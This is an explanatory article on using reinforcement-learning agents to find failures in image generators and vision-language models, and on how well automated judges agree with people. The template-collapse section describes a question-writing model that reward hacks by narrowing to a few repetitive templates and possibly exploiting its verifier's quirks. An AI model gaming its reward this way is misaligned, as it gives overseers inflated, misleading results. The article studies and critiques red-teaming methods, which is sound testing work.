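If only two professions can be kept, a screen based on average scores drops "artist", which removes the artist in a classroom, by far the worst score in the table. A screen that tests every profession in a single place, such as the corporate office, also drops "artist". Testing the words in pairs would catch this case, but it requires more images, and a failure that depends on all three words could still be missed. Later training cannot correct the mistake, because the agent never encounters a discarded word.

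The agent in the October paper may never have tested the combination that produced the most failures in the ICML paper, a distinctive artist in a research center. The October paper's appendix prints a long and a short list of words, and the short one contains neither "distinctive" nor "artist". If the agent worked from the short list, it could not have tested that combination. If it did test it, GPT-4o may have found nothing wrong with the images, since the reward had changed between the two papers.

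The appendix labels the short list as the words before screening and the long list as the words after it. Screening can only remove words, and every word on the short list is also on the long one, so the labels are probably swapped, which affects how the results should be read.

### Three ways of learning from a score

The October paper compares three learning methods. All three receive the same kind of reward but differ in how they use past rewards to make the next choice.

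DQN learns to predict the reward for each combination. It usually picks the combination with the highest prediction, but with a certain probability it picks one at random. Suppose it predicts 300 for a writer in a think tank and 340 for an inventor in a startup. Apart from the random picks, it will choose the inventor until new scores lower that prediction below 300. A few lucky early scores can therefore make it pick the same combination for a long time. The usual practice of gradually lowering the share of random picks makes this more likely.

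Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has no such favourite. It learns a probability for each combination, draws its next choice from those probabilities, and afterwards raises the probability of choices that earned more than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that, without a constraint, the updates would become excessively large. PPO therefore maximises

min( *r* *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* ),

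where *r* is the new probability of a choice divided by the old one, and *A*, the advantage, is how much better the choice did than expected. The clip function holds *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If there are 64 equally likely combinations, each starts at about 1.6%. With ε at 0.2, a good score gives PPO a reason to raise that to 1.9% in one update, and no reason to go further.

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) also learns probabilities and uses the advantage, but without the clipping.

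All three methods can plan ahead, which is useful in tasks where a choice affects later situations. In the first version of this experiment, the next template was random regardless of the words the agent had chosen, so there was nothing to plan. The task resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Much simpler methods exist for that problem, and they would have made a useful comparison.

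### How the choices were spread

To describe how widely each method spread its choices, Sagar and colleagues use entropy. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of attempts that went to combination *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>.

The entropy is 0 bits if all attempts go to one combination and 6 bits if they spread evenly over 64. An entropy of *H* bits corresponds to an even spread over 2<sup>*H*</sup> combinations, which gives the third row below.

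| | DQN | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest count for one combination | 812 | 26 | 47 |
| Entropy | 1.67 | 5.95 | 5.60 |
| Equivalent even spread, if the entropy is in bits | 3 | 62 | 49 |
| Total reward | 362,130 | 444,624 | 437,238 |

Sagar and colleagues take these figures to mean that DQN quickly settles on one failure, which suits simple cases, while PPO and A2C explore more widely, which suits complex ones. They call PPO particularly effective for mapping the whole range of actions.

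PPO's result could also be explained by random selection. The combinations with the highest reward were [1,1,1] for PPO, [1,0,3] for DQN and [3,0,3] for A2C, where each digit is the position of a word in its list, counting from zero. No digit is above 3, which suggests four words per list and 64 combinations. The maximum entropy would then be 6 bits, and PPO reached 5.95. Picking 1,000 times from 64 combinations uniformly at random would also give an expected entropy of about 5.95, because chance makes the spread slightly uneven, and the most common combination would come up about 25 times. PPO's came up 26 times, so these measures can't distinguish the trained policy from one that had learned nothing.

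This inference rests on two assumptions. The first is that the entropy is in bits, although the paper does not state the base of the logarithm. The ICML paper reports an entropy of 6.92 for random search over 125 distortions, where the maximum is 6.97 in bits but only 4.83 with natural logarithms, so the researchers were using bits then. The second assumption is that there were 64 combinations. If the agent had used the long list of 900, PPO's choices would have been far from uniform. But three combinations drawn at random from that list would have no digit above 3 only about once in 2,800 tries.

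The lengths of the runs are also uncertain, but 1,000 attempts would fit DQN's figures too. Its most frequent combination would then account for 81% of the attempts. If the rest were spread evenly over the other 63 combinations, the entropy would be about 1.8, close to the 1.67 in the table.

PPO may have learned so little because it collects a batch of attempts before each update. With a batch of 2,048, a common setting, a run of 1,000 attempts would end before the first update. Another possibility is that GPT-4o gave all combinations similar scores, which would leave little to learn. The three methods also disagreed on the worst combination. DQN's and A2C's picks shared a profession and a place, but among three random picks, at least one pair would share two or more words about 40% of the time.

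The reward totals are harder to reconcile with the idea that DQN found a serious failure. If each run had 1,000 attempts, PPO averaged 445 per picture and DQN 362, so PPO collected 23% more reward while choosing almost at random. If the 188 attempts DQN spent on other combinations also averaged 445, the combination it chose most often averaged only 343. DQN would then have spent four fifths of its run on a combination that GPT-4o rated as *better* drawn than most. If DQN's run was longer than the others, its average reward was even lower.

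Random choice achieved a higher total than DQN, at least on the scores that DQN was trained to raise. This weakens the conclusion that DQN is efficient at finding a single failure. A higher total for DQN would not have been conclusive, however, because a policy trained to raise scores also gets credit for GPT-4o's false alarms.

The October table has no row for random search, which would have revealed this immediately. With only 64 combinations, the researchers could also have skipped learning and generated 15 images for each, 960 in all. This would have given them an average score for each combination and an indication of how much chance might have affected it. In the ICML paper, 1,000 attempts with Stable Diffusion took about 25 minutes with any of the search methods, not counting the time GPT-4o now needs for scoring.

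The argument for a trained agent is stronger when there are too many combinations to test them all. Sagar and colleagues ran their first version with up to 15,625 combinations and found that the computing time did not grow exponentially. This shows that such a search is computationally feasible, but not whether it finds failures faster than chance in so large a space.

Their later work on robots, *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024), gives better evidence that PPO can learn to find failures. The tester looks for conditions, such as the colour of a table or the lighting, under which a robot arm fails at its task. The reward comes from recorded successes and failures of the arm, not from a model's judgement. The researchers tested the trained policies on 500 pairs of one success and one failure. For each pair, the policy had to pick the condition more likely to make the arm fail. PPO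 was right in 76% to 84% of pairs, depending on the task, and A2C in 72% to 79%. Random choice would be right half the time.

GPT-4o, given the same job without examples, was right in 32% to 57% of cases. Predicting whether an arm will drop something is harder than judging a finished picture, so this result is little evidence of how well GPT-4o judges images. But it suggests that recorded outcomes are the safer reward where they exist. Sagar and colleagues again chose PPO partly for its high entropy, and this time they had a test that could distinguish broad exploration from a failure to learn.

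### Fine-tuning the generator

Both papers also describe repairing the model under test. The researchers had DALL·E 3, another text-to-image model, draw equal numbers of men and women for the prompts in question. They then trained Stable Diffusion on these pictures with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original network unchanged. After this fine-tuning, the ratio of men to women in Stable Diffusion's pictures fell from 1.65 to 1.16. The number of pictures in which a person could not make out the gender, because of poor quality or an obstruction, fell by 43%.

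These results do not show what GPT-4o contributed. The ICML paper gives the same three figures in nearly the same words, and its rewards came from people and from CLIP. The papers describe different training, with four passes through the pictures in one and ten in the other. But two separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree to the second decimal place, so the October paper most likely repeats the earlier result.

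The share of men among the recognisable people fell from 62% to 54%. How much this means depends on the number of pictures. With 100 recognisable people before and 100 after, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in five. With 1,000 of each, it would very rarely do so.

The two improvements are also connected. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures were unclear at first. The ratio of 1.65 then means about 50 men and 30 women. After a 43% drop, 11 are unclear, and the ratio of 1.16 means about 48 men and 41 women. The number of men barely changes in this example, so most of the shift comes from the extra pictures in which a woman is now recognisable. Stable Diffusion may have been drawing women in those pictures before, but too badly for raters to recognise them. Counting the raters' best guesses for the unclear pictures would help to separate a change in whom the model draws from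 a change in how well it draws them.

The search for failures may also have been unnecessary. Training on equal numbers of men and women would probably have moved the ratio for many other prompts about professions too. To show that the search helped, the researchers would have to fine-tune a second copy of the model on pictures for randomly chosen prompts and compare the two.

*RoboMD* comes closer to such a test. When Sagar and colleagues retrained a robot arm on the failures that their agent ranked highest, the arm's accuracy rose from 68% to 93%. Training on all known failures gave only 85%, even though it used 9 gigabytes of data instead of 1.3.

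Fine-tuning can also move a failure elsewhere. In the ICML paper, the worst combination was the distinctive artist in a research center before fine-tuning and a distinctive scientist in a corporate office afterwards. Some combination will always be the worst, so a new one is not a concern by itself. The researchers advise examining it and repeating the fine-tuning if it matters.

### One to four human choices

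A person has to decide whether a failure matters. Sagar and colleagues argue that this takes very little human work if it is done after the search. The agent first maps the failures, and a person then looks at the map, opens sample pictures for any point on it, and selects the failures to repair. In practice, the person made between one and four choices, whereas the human reward in the same paper took 1,000 ratings.

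Their main reason is that the agent has no information about where people will use the target. In their example, an object detector for a self-driving car fails equally often in snow and in rain. The search ranks the two the same, but developers working for a tropical city can ignore the snow and focus on the rain. A person can quickly supply this kind of knowledge, which an automatic score doesn't include. The researchers make a similar case for the start of the process, when someone has to decide which words or distortions to try, and compare it to financial auditing, where people learn from experience where to look.

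The argument works well for choosing among real failures. With GPT-4o as the judge, the person would also have to notice when a reported failure is not real, which they could do by opening the sample pictures. But pictures that GPT-4o wrongly passed and words that the screening removed will not be on the map, so the person would not see them. After a run like DQN's, most of the samples would come from a single combination, and the person would have little to choose from.

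## Question generators trained by reinforcement learning

The agent in Sagar and colleagues' last image experiment chose three words for a template that GPT-4o had written. More recent agents write the whole question. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a VLM trained to look at a photograph and ask questions that another VLM would get wrong. Unlike the GPT-4o experiment, the study also compared the trained VLM with untrained question-writers and used a separate model to check the verdicts.

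### Questioner, target and verifier

The system has three models: a questioner, a target and a verifier. Training changes only the questioner, which writes two questions about a photograph, one after the other, so that the second can differ from the first. The target answers both questions. The verifier sees the photograph, questions and answers, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether each question is valid and each answer correct.

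A valid question must meet four criteria: it is grammatical; it stands alone and is not composed of several questions; answering it requires information from the image; and it has one unambiguous answer.

The reward for a question is

*R* = *a* (*s* + *w*) *V* (1 − *C*) − *b* (1 − *V*),

where *V* is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, *C* is 1 if the target answered correctly and 0 otherwise, and *a* and *b* are scale factors. The two remaining terms reward variety. The first, *s*, is 1 minus the similarity between the question and the closest earlier question about the same photograph that the target got wrong. The second, *w*, is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is how often earlier questions, about any photograph, opened with the same two words.

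Suppose the questioner asks "How many forks are on the table?" and both scale factors are 1. If the closest earlier question has a similarity of 0.6, *s* is 0.4. If "How many" has already come up four times, *w* is 1/5, or 0.2. When the question is valid and the target gets it wrong, the reward is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The reward is 0 if the target answers a valid question correctly, and −1 if the question is invalid, whatever the target answers.

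If the questioner then asks the same question again, the closest earlier question is identical, so *s* drops to 0 and *w* to 1/6. The reward falls from 0.6 to 0.17, although the target is just as wrong as before. The lower reward pushes the questioner to move on from failures it has already found.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Jain and colleagues train the questioner with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of the PPO method described above. PPO needs an estimate of the expected reward, which usually comes from a second network. In GRPO, the questioner instead makes several attempts at the same photograph, and their average reward serves as the estimate. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

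Suppose four attempts at a photograph, with one question each, receive rewards of 0.6, 0, 0 and −1. The average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.57, so the advantages are about 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −1.6. Training makes the first question more likely and the last, which was invalid, less likely. The two questions that the target answered correctly also become slightly more likely, because their rewards were above the group average. If all four attempts receive the same reward, the questioner learns nothing from that photograph.

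As in PPO, clipping limits how much each update can change the questioner. A KL penalty, which grows as the questioner's probabilities move away from those of the original model, helps keep the questions readable.

### Results on 1,000 photographs

The photographs were a random sample of 1,000 from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. In the main comparison, the questioner and the target both started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model was the verifier during training. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, judged validity and correctness for the final figures.

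The researchers compared their method with four others. The first prompted the untrained questioner. The second, an earlier prompting method called ConMe, uses the target's first answers to write a second round of questions. The third fine-tuned the questioner on questions from existing benchmarks of VLM weaknesses. The fourth, expert iteration, ran for five rounds. In each round, the researchers fine-tuned the questioner on the questions that the verifier identified as having exposed failures.

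| Method | Valid questions | Failure discovery rate | Valid failures per 100 questions | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 27 | 109 |
| Fine-tuning on benchmarks | 83.9% | 37.0% | 31 | 99 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 34 | 103 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 31 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 40 | 126 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 44 | 109 |

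The failure discovery rate counts only valid questions, which makes ConMe look better than it was because nearly a quarter of its questions were invalid. Expert iteration scores higher than ConMe in the fourth column, which is the product of the two before it. Expert iteration is also the fairer comparison for reinforcement learning, since both learn from the same verifier's verdicts. Reinforcement learning found about 17% more valid failures per question than expert iteration.

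Using Gemini as a separate evaluator makes these gains more credible. A questioner that had only learned to exploit the Qwen verifier's quirks would have gained little under Gemini, whose judgements matched people's 80% of the time on validity and 75% of the time on correctness. Mistakes that both models make could still inflate the result.

Larger targets were harder to fool. Against Qwen3-VL-8B, the 3-billion-parameter questioner reached 29.4% after reinforcement learning, and a 7-billion-parameter questioner reached 39.0%. Each questioner did best against the model it had started from, possibly because it shared that model's weaknesses.

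Jain and colleagues write that the lead over expert iteration widens as the target becomes more capable, but their figures do not show a steady increase. With the smaller questioner, the lead was 9 percentage points against the 3-billion-parameter target, 16 against the 7-billion one and 6 against the 8-billion one. With the larger questioner, it was 11, 23 and 12 points.

### Harder questions or different ones

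All the methods in the table tested the same target, so the failure rate rose from 32.2% to 47.6% because the questions changed, not because the target got worse. The tester can raise the rate by devoting a larger share of its questions to things the target is bad at, or by generating harder questions about the same things.

If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of questions about skill *i* and *f*<sub>i</sub> the target's failure rate on them, the overall rate is

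*F* = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose a target fails on 60% of counting questions and 20% of colour questions. A tester that divides its questions evenly between the two types finds a failure rate of 40%. A tester that asks about counting nine times out of ten finds a rate of 56%, even though its questions of each type are no harder than the first tester's.

The researchers had models label the skills each question required, then averaged the failure rates of skills that occurred more than 100 times, weighting each skill equally. This average would stay at 40% in the counting example, but in the experiment it rose from 33.4% for the untrained questioner to 48.3% after reinforcement learning. That 14.9-point gain is nearly as large as the 15.4-point gain in the overall rate, so most of the improvement seems to have come from harder questions within each skill. The set of common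 skills can differ somewhat between methods, and the accuracy of the labels depends on the models that assigned them.

It is less clear why the later questions are hard. They are longer and describe objects indirectly, for example by a "surface sprinkled with granular elements". One asks which traffic light is directly to the left of a train and also south-west of a stop sign above it. Jain and colleagues give this question as an example of multi-step reasoning, but a wrong answer could come from misreading the sentence as easily as from misreading the picture. It's also unclear what a right answer would be, since the question already describes the traffic light it asks for. Asking the same target a simpler version of the question would help show whether the difficulty lies in the language or the image.

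The researchers also list 11 skills that only the trained questioners tested, such as detecting damage and comparing parts. The target failed on about half of these questions. But the analysis leaves out any skill with 20 or fewer questions, so a skill missing from a method's list may have been rare rather than absent. For example, the researchers list recognising user interfaces as a skill the trained questioners missed, but another table shows a failure rate of 56.6% for it under the trained 3-billion-parameter questioner.

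### Template collapse

To find out what each part of the reward contributed, the researchers removed parts of it and trained the questioner again.

| Reward | Valid questions | Failure discovery rate | Variety of openings | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| No penalty for invalid questions | 75.8% | 47.5% | 0.56 | 123 |
| No reward for new openings | 87.2% | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
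| No reward for variety of either kind | 89.7% | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |

After training, the questioner with the highest failure rate used only a few templates, such as "How many ...", a form of template collapse that Jain and colleagues call reward hacking. The untrained questioner had scored 0.30 for variety of openings, so training had made its questions more uniform.

But a questioner rewarded only for valid failures did learn to produce them, and the judges rated 60 of every 100 questions it wrote as valid failures. If the target really can't count, an engineer should know that, but after the first hundred miscounts, another adds little. Counting is also a known weakness of VLMs, including those that serve as judges, so some of the extra failures may be the judges' own miscounts. Checking a sample of the counting questions by hand would show how many.

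The collapse in variety was also limited mostly to how the questions began. The questioner trained without a reward for variety still tested 108 skills, about as many as the untrained one.

The measure of openings is also weak evidence in the other direction. It is the entropy of the first two words, apparently rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the complete reward is higher when the first two words are rare. A high score therefore mainly confirms that training increased what it rewarded. The questioner could also raise its score with small changes, because "What traffic" counts as a new opening even though it is only "What" followed by the name of an object. When the reward depended on just the first word, the questioner replaced "What" with "How" without changing much else, and the failure rate was 64.0%.

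### Why rewards narrow the questions

Collapse can happen even with a reliable judge. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions given to robot-control models and used a physical simulator to check whether the robot had completed its task. They report that standard reinforcement learning still often settles on trivial or repetitive failures. Their method, which aims for varied instructions, cut the models' average success rate from 93.3% to 5.9%. However, the simulator checks only whether the robot completed the task, such as picking up a cup, and not whether the reworded instruction still clearly asked for it.

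The mathematics makes narrowing likely. If a KL penalty of strength β restrains the training, the best policy gives question *q* a probability proportional to

π<sub>0</sub>(*q*) exp( *R*(*q*) / β ),

where π<sub>0</sub>(*q*) is its probability under the original model and *R*(*q*) its average reward. Suppose a counting question earns 0.7 on average and a question about a road sign earns 0.6. With β at 0.02, training multiplies the odds in favour of the counting question by e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. A small difference in reward becomes a nearly exclusive preference.

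Equal rewards do not solve this, because the exponential factors then cancel and the policy keeps the original model's relative probabilities, which may already be lopsided. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that the best policy tends to have a single peak under common settings, with a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct outputs. More training would bring the questioner closer to that peak.

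*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Halving an outcome's probability then doubles its scaled reward, and the policy ends up choosing outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. The bonus of 1/(1 + *n*) for rare openings is a rough version of the same idea, applied to the first two words of a question instead of the whole question.

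A questioner can also make its questions longer. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), a study of text-only models, a question-writer trained without human examples wrote increasingly long and less varied questions. The longer questions appeared more difficult but didn't require more complex reasoning. Adding a little human-written material kept both length and variety stable. Questions also grew longer in the photograph experiment, so a report on such a tester should give failure rates for questions of similar length.

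### Preferences in place of rewards

In *FuzzingRL*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) guard against narrow questioning differently, by choosing the subject of each question in advance. They borrow from fuzz testing, in which software engineers run a program on many automatically varied inputs. They list 24 capabilities, such as colour, counting, occlusion and reading text, and eight styles of question. One style rewords the question, and another adds a negation ("What color is the apple not?"). A third asks about something that contradicts expectations, such as a hand with six fingers, and a fourth adds a hypothetical change to the scene.

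The styles lowered the target's accuracy before any reinforcement learning. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the questions, the target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had an accuracy of 93.3% without the styles and 85.3% with them.

The trained question-writer is a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It first learns from examples covering all 192 combinations of capability and style, then trains in rounds.

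1. For one photograph and one capability, the question-writer produces several questions in different styles.
2. The target answers them.
3. A judge gives each question a score: 1 if the target's answer is wrong, 0 if it is right, and −1 if the image does not allow an answer.
4. The question with the highest score and the one with the lowest form a preference pair.
5. Training makes the question-writer favour the first over the second.

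Suppose the capability is counting and the photograph shows a street. "How many cars are there?" scores 0 because the target answers it correctly. "If 20 cars were added, how many would there be?" scores 1 because the target gets it wrong. "How many cars are inside the garage?" scores −1 because the garage door is closed. The second and third questions form the pair, and the first has no effect on this update. Because both questions in the pair concern the same photograph and capability, the question-writer can't gain an advantage by switching to a harder photograph or capability.

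The fifth step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works from comparisons and does not need a numerical reward. Let *r*<sup>+</sup> be the probability that the question-writer now gives the preferred question, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. Let *r*<sup>−</sup> be the same ratio for the rejected question. The main part of the loss that training reduces is

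−ln σ( β ln( *r*<sup>+</sup> / *r*<sup>−</sup> ) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. At first both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred question becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, *r*<sup>+</sup>/*r*<sup>−</sup> is 4, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Xu and colleagues add a KL penalty, as in the GRPO experiment.

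Over four rounds, the target's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 65.5%. People labelled the answers in this evaluation, which makes the result more reliable than one based on a model's judgments. About 8% of the trained model's questions were unanswerable.

The paper says that its figures comparing question-writers all came from tests on GPT-4o, but the 34.5% is exactly the error rate of the Qwen target, and the two rates for the 72-billion-parameter writer also match the Qwen accuracies given above. Most likely, the whole comparison used the Qwen target and the label is wrong. If so, questions in the eight styles led to errors 9.6% of the time when GPT-4o wrote them and 14.7% when the 72-billion-parameter model did, both well below 34.5%.

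The 13.4% the small model reached after learning from examples is a better baseline than its untrained score of 0% for judging what the preference training added. The paper also describes the increase from 0%, but all of the untrained model's questions were unanswerable, so that figure mostly shows that it could not yet do the task.

The question-writer produces one question for each pairing of a photograph with a capability from a fixed list, so a shift from colour questions to counting questions can't explain the fall in accuracy. The question-writer can still change the style and wording within each capability, and adding 20 imaginary cars turns a counting question into one that also requires arithmetic. The fixed list also limits the search to 24 kinds of failure.

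Xu and colleagues measure variety by the share of questions about the same photograph that are not duplicates, which was 91.5% for the trained model. Questions about 24 capabilities should differ anyway, so a high score is weak evidence of variety. The model could also ask "If 20 more were added, how many would there be?" about every photograph in the collection without lowering its score. Comparing the share of questions in each style before and after training would be a better test for template collapse.

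Some of the reported patterns are more informative than the overall rate. The target tended to answer "yes" too often to yes-or-no questions, and its counts became much less accurate above five objects. Its answer could also change when a question said "closer to the camera" instead of "closer to you". This last pattern is convincing evidence of a fault even without an answer key, because the two questions mean the same thing and at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong.

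### When to ask a person

During training, GPT-4o does most of the judging. It labels every answer five times and gives a confidence score each time. The system accepts the majority label if at least four runs agree and each of those runs has a confidence of 0.90 or more. Otherwise, a person chooses the label.

The gate separates easier cases from harder ones, since GPT-4o's labels matched people's on 88% of the high-confidence cases and 61% of the others. It works best against errors that vary from run to run. If GPT-4o misses the same half-hidden fork in all five runs and gives its count with high confidence each time, the wrong label passes the gate.

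The gate also makes the cost of human labelling depend on which questions the question-writer learns to generate. As the questions become harder, GPT-4o will probably be uncertain more often, so more of them will go to people. Xu and colleagues do not report the share of questions referred to people in each round, which would show whether the method stays affordable.

*SEAM* (2026), a framework for finding hallucinations, puts doubtful answers in a separate category. Its judge scores answers from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 counting as clear hallucinations, 7 to 10 as well-grounded answers, and scores in between as inconclusive. This keeps vague answers from being counted as failures, though they may still matter to a user who needed a definite reply. A separate verifier checks the questions first and sends back corrections when they are ambiguous or poorly tied to the image. If a valid question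 does not produce a clear hallucination, the system uses the target's answer to revise the question.

### Transfer to other targets

Training a new question generator for every target model is expensive, so Xu and colleagues tested whether their generator also worked on models it had not been trained against. They generated one set of questions from new photographs and gave it to five other VLMs. People again labelled the answers.

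| Model tested | Accuracy on the generated questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 69.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 67.5% |

These accuracies would be more informative alongside results for an untrained question-writer, because an 11-billion-parameter model might do poorly on ordinary questions too. The error rates of three other VLMs during training are better evidence. They rose for about four rounds and then levelled off or fell, while the original target's error rate kept rising. The question-writer thus seems to have found weaknesses shared by VLMs in the early rounds and weaknesses specific to the target in the later ones.

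The original target's accuracy of 65.5% was also lower than that of every model in the table, including two much smaller ones. If the questions were similarly difficult, this is another sign of specialisation.

The researchers stopped after round four because transfer was best there. They used the other VLMs' results to choose that round, so those results are probably better than a new model would give, though the difference should be small because there were only a few rounds to choose from.

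The photograph experiment also compared targets, using Qwen models of three sizes. Signs, logos and labels remained hard for all three, but the smallest model failed 58.2% of the questions about fine differences and the largest only 12.2%. Jain and colleagues infer that greater size alone does not fix the difficulty with signs, logos and labels. They may be right, but each target had its own trained questioner, so the questions differed too. Giving all three models the same questions would settle it.

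### Rewards that need no correct answer

Some systems score questions without asking a judge which answer is right. *RISE* (2026), which generates questions to train VLMs, asks the target the same question several times and records the share *c* of its most common answer. The difficulty score is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *c*. If the most common answer appears five times in ten, the score is at its maximum of 0.5, and if all ten answers agree, it is 0. The full reward also includes terms for validity and for variety in the skills tested.

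This is a sensible way to find questions at the edge of a model's ability, which are useful for training, but it would be a poor way to find mistakes the model makes every time. If a model answers "two ears" all ten times it is shown the four-eared rabbit, the question scores zero for difficulty because the answers are the same.

In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) compare the target's answer with the one that a group of other VLMs agrees on. Their tester, a fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, writes questions and can also have an image model redraw or edit the photograph. It earns a reward of 1 when the target's answer differs in meaning from that shared answer, and 0 otherwise. They train the tester with GRPO, as in the photograph experiment.

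The reported effect is larger than in either of the other two experiments. Over 20,000 attempts against PaliGemma2-3B, prompting alone exposed an error 21.4% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the trained tester. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to check the answers, and people reviewed the cases on which the two models disagreed.

A manual check suggests that the second figure, 91.1%, is too high. Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 questions on which the target and the other models disagreed. The target was wrong on 81.3% of them. Another 11.5% were ambiguous, with both answers acceptable, and for 7.2% the image did not contain the answer. If only 81.3% of disagreements are real failures, the failure rate across all attempts is unlikely to be 91.1% unless the target and the other models often gave the same wrong answer. The automatic check probably counted many ambiguous questions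 as errors. The two samples may also have come from different versions of the tester. Even at 81%, the gain over prompting would be very large.

Retraining gives some independent evidence that the failures are real. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on material the tester had generated, its score on the benchmark MMBench rose from 67.6 to 75.0. Fine-tuning on the same photographs with questions from an untrained model raised it to 69.6, so most of the improvement came from the tester's questions and altered images. Mostly faulty questions would be unlikely to help this much on a test written by other people.

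Using agreement as the standard limits what the tester can find. The tester gets no reward for a mistake that all the models make, and SABRE's results suggest that current VLMs share many mistakes. If only the target is right, the tester is rewarded for a failure that did not happen. The approach is best suited to the researchers' original question of how two models differ. For example, it found that the 28-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma2 was worse than the 3-billion-parameter version at counting and recognising colours in difficult images, a difference that average benchmark scores did not show.

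## How often automated judges agree with people

Most of the failure rates in the last section depend on a judge's verdicts. To check a judge, researchers usually have people label a sample of the same outputs and count how often the judge agrees with them. Published agreement rates range from under 60% to over 95%, but some of the lower rates are better evidence that a judge is reliable than some of the higher ones.

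### What a judge can score without looking

Imagine 100 pictures, of which people mark 90 as correct and 10 as failures. A judge that always answers "correct" agrees with them on 90 pictures and catches none of the failures. Chance-corrected measures remove this advantage. Let *p*<sub>o</sub> be the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected if the judge gave out the same number of passes and failures at random. Cohen's kappa is then

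κ = ( *p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub> ) / ( 1 − *p*<sub>e</sub> ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that labels every picture correct, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as *p*<sub>o</sub>, so kappa is 0. Another judge might pass 84 of the 90 correct pictures and flag 6 of the 10 failures. It also agrees with people on 90 pictures, but its *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.80 and its kappa is 0.49. By a common convention, values above 0.61 count as substantial agreement.

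Scott's pi uses the same formula but pools both sets of verdicts to calculate chance agreement. In the example, 95% of the pooled verdicts are "correct", so chance agreement is 0.905 and pi is −0.05.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, notes that it can be low even when raw agreement is high. For example, a judge might catch 80% of failures (its sensitivity) and pass 90% of correct outputs (its specificity). If half of the outputs are failures, it agrees with people 85% of the time and has a kappa of 0.70. If only 5% are failures, the same judge's agreement rises to 89.5%, but its kappa falls to 0.39. Reporting sensitivity and specificity is therefore more informative. *OSReward* (2026), which tests 27 VLMs as judges of agents that operate computers, reports both and averages them into a balanced accuracy. A judge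 that always gives the same verdict scores 50% on that measure, however common failures are.

### FineGRAIN and VQAScore

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, compared a judge with people on 27 types of failure in text-to-image models, including wrong counts, misspelt signs and distorted hands. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each type by hand. Flux and four versions of Stable Diffusion drew a picture for every prompt, about 3,750 in all, and a person marked whether each picture contained the failure. The judge works in three steps:

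1. Llama3-70B, a language model, turns the prompt into a question, using a template for that type of failure. If the prompt asks for two red apples and three yellow bananas, the question is how many apples and how many bananas there are.
2. Molmo-72B, a VLM, receives the picture and answers the question.
3. Llama3-70B compares the answer with the prompt, decides whether the picture failed, and gives a reason and a score.

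Hayes and colleagues compared this judge with VQAScore, an earlier measure that gives a VLM the picture and the whole prompt. The score is the VLM's estimate of the probability that the picture shows what the prompt describes. They converted the score into a verdict using a threshold of 0.9. On average, VQAScore agreed with people 57.7% of the time, and the FineGRAIN judge did so 67.4% of the time.

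Neither result is impressive given how often the generators failed. Averaged over the 27 types, people marked 33.4% of the pictures as correct, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with them 66.6% of the time. The FineGRAIN judge did barely better, and VQAScore did worse. Some of the ten-point gap between them may come from the FineGRAIN judge being stricter. VQAScores tend to be high, and when two thirds of the pictures are failures, a stricter judge agrees with people more often even if it is no better at telling good pictures from bad ones.

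This comparison assumes that the averages cover all the pictures. Hayes and colleagues write that they first selected prompts on which at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed. Giving the same answer every time would probably be less successful on those prompts. But that selection would have removed every counting and long-text prompt, because no generator got any of those right, and both types appear in the results. The averages therefore most likely cover the full set.

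### High and low agreement by type of failure

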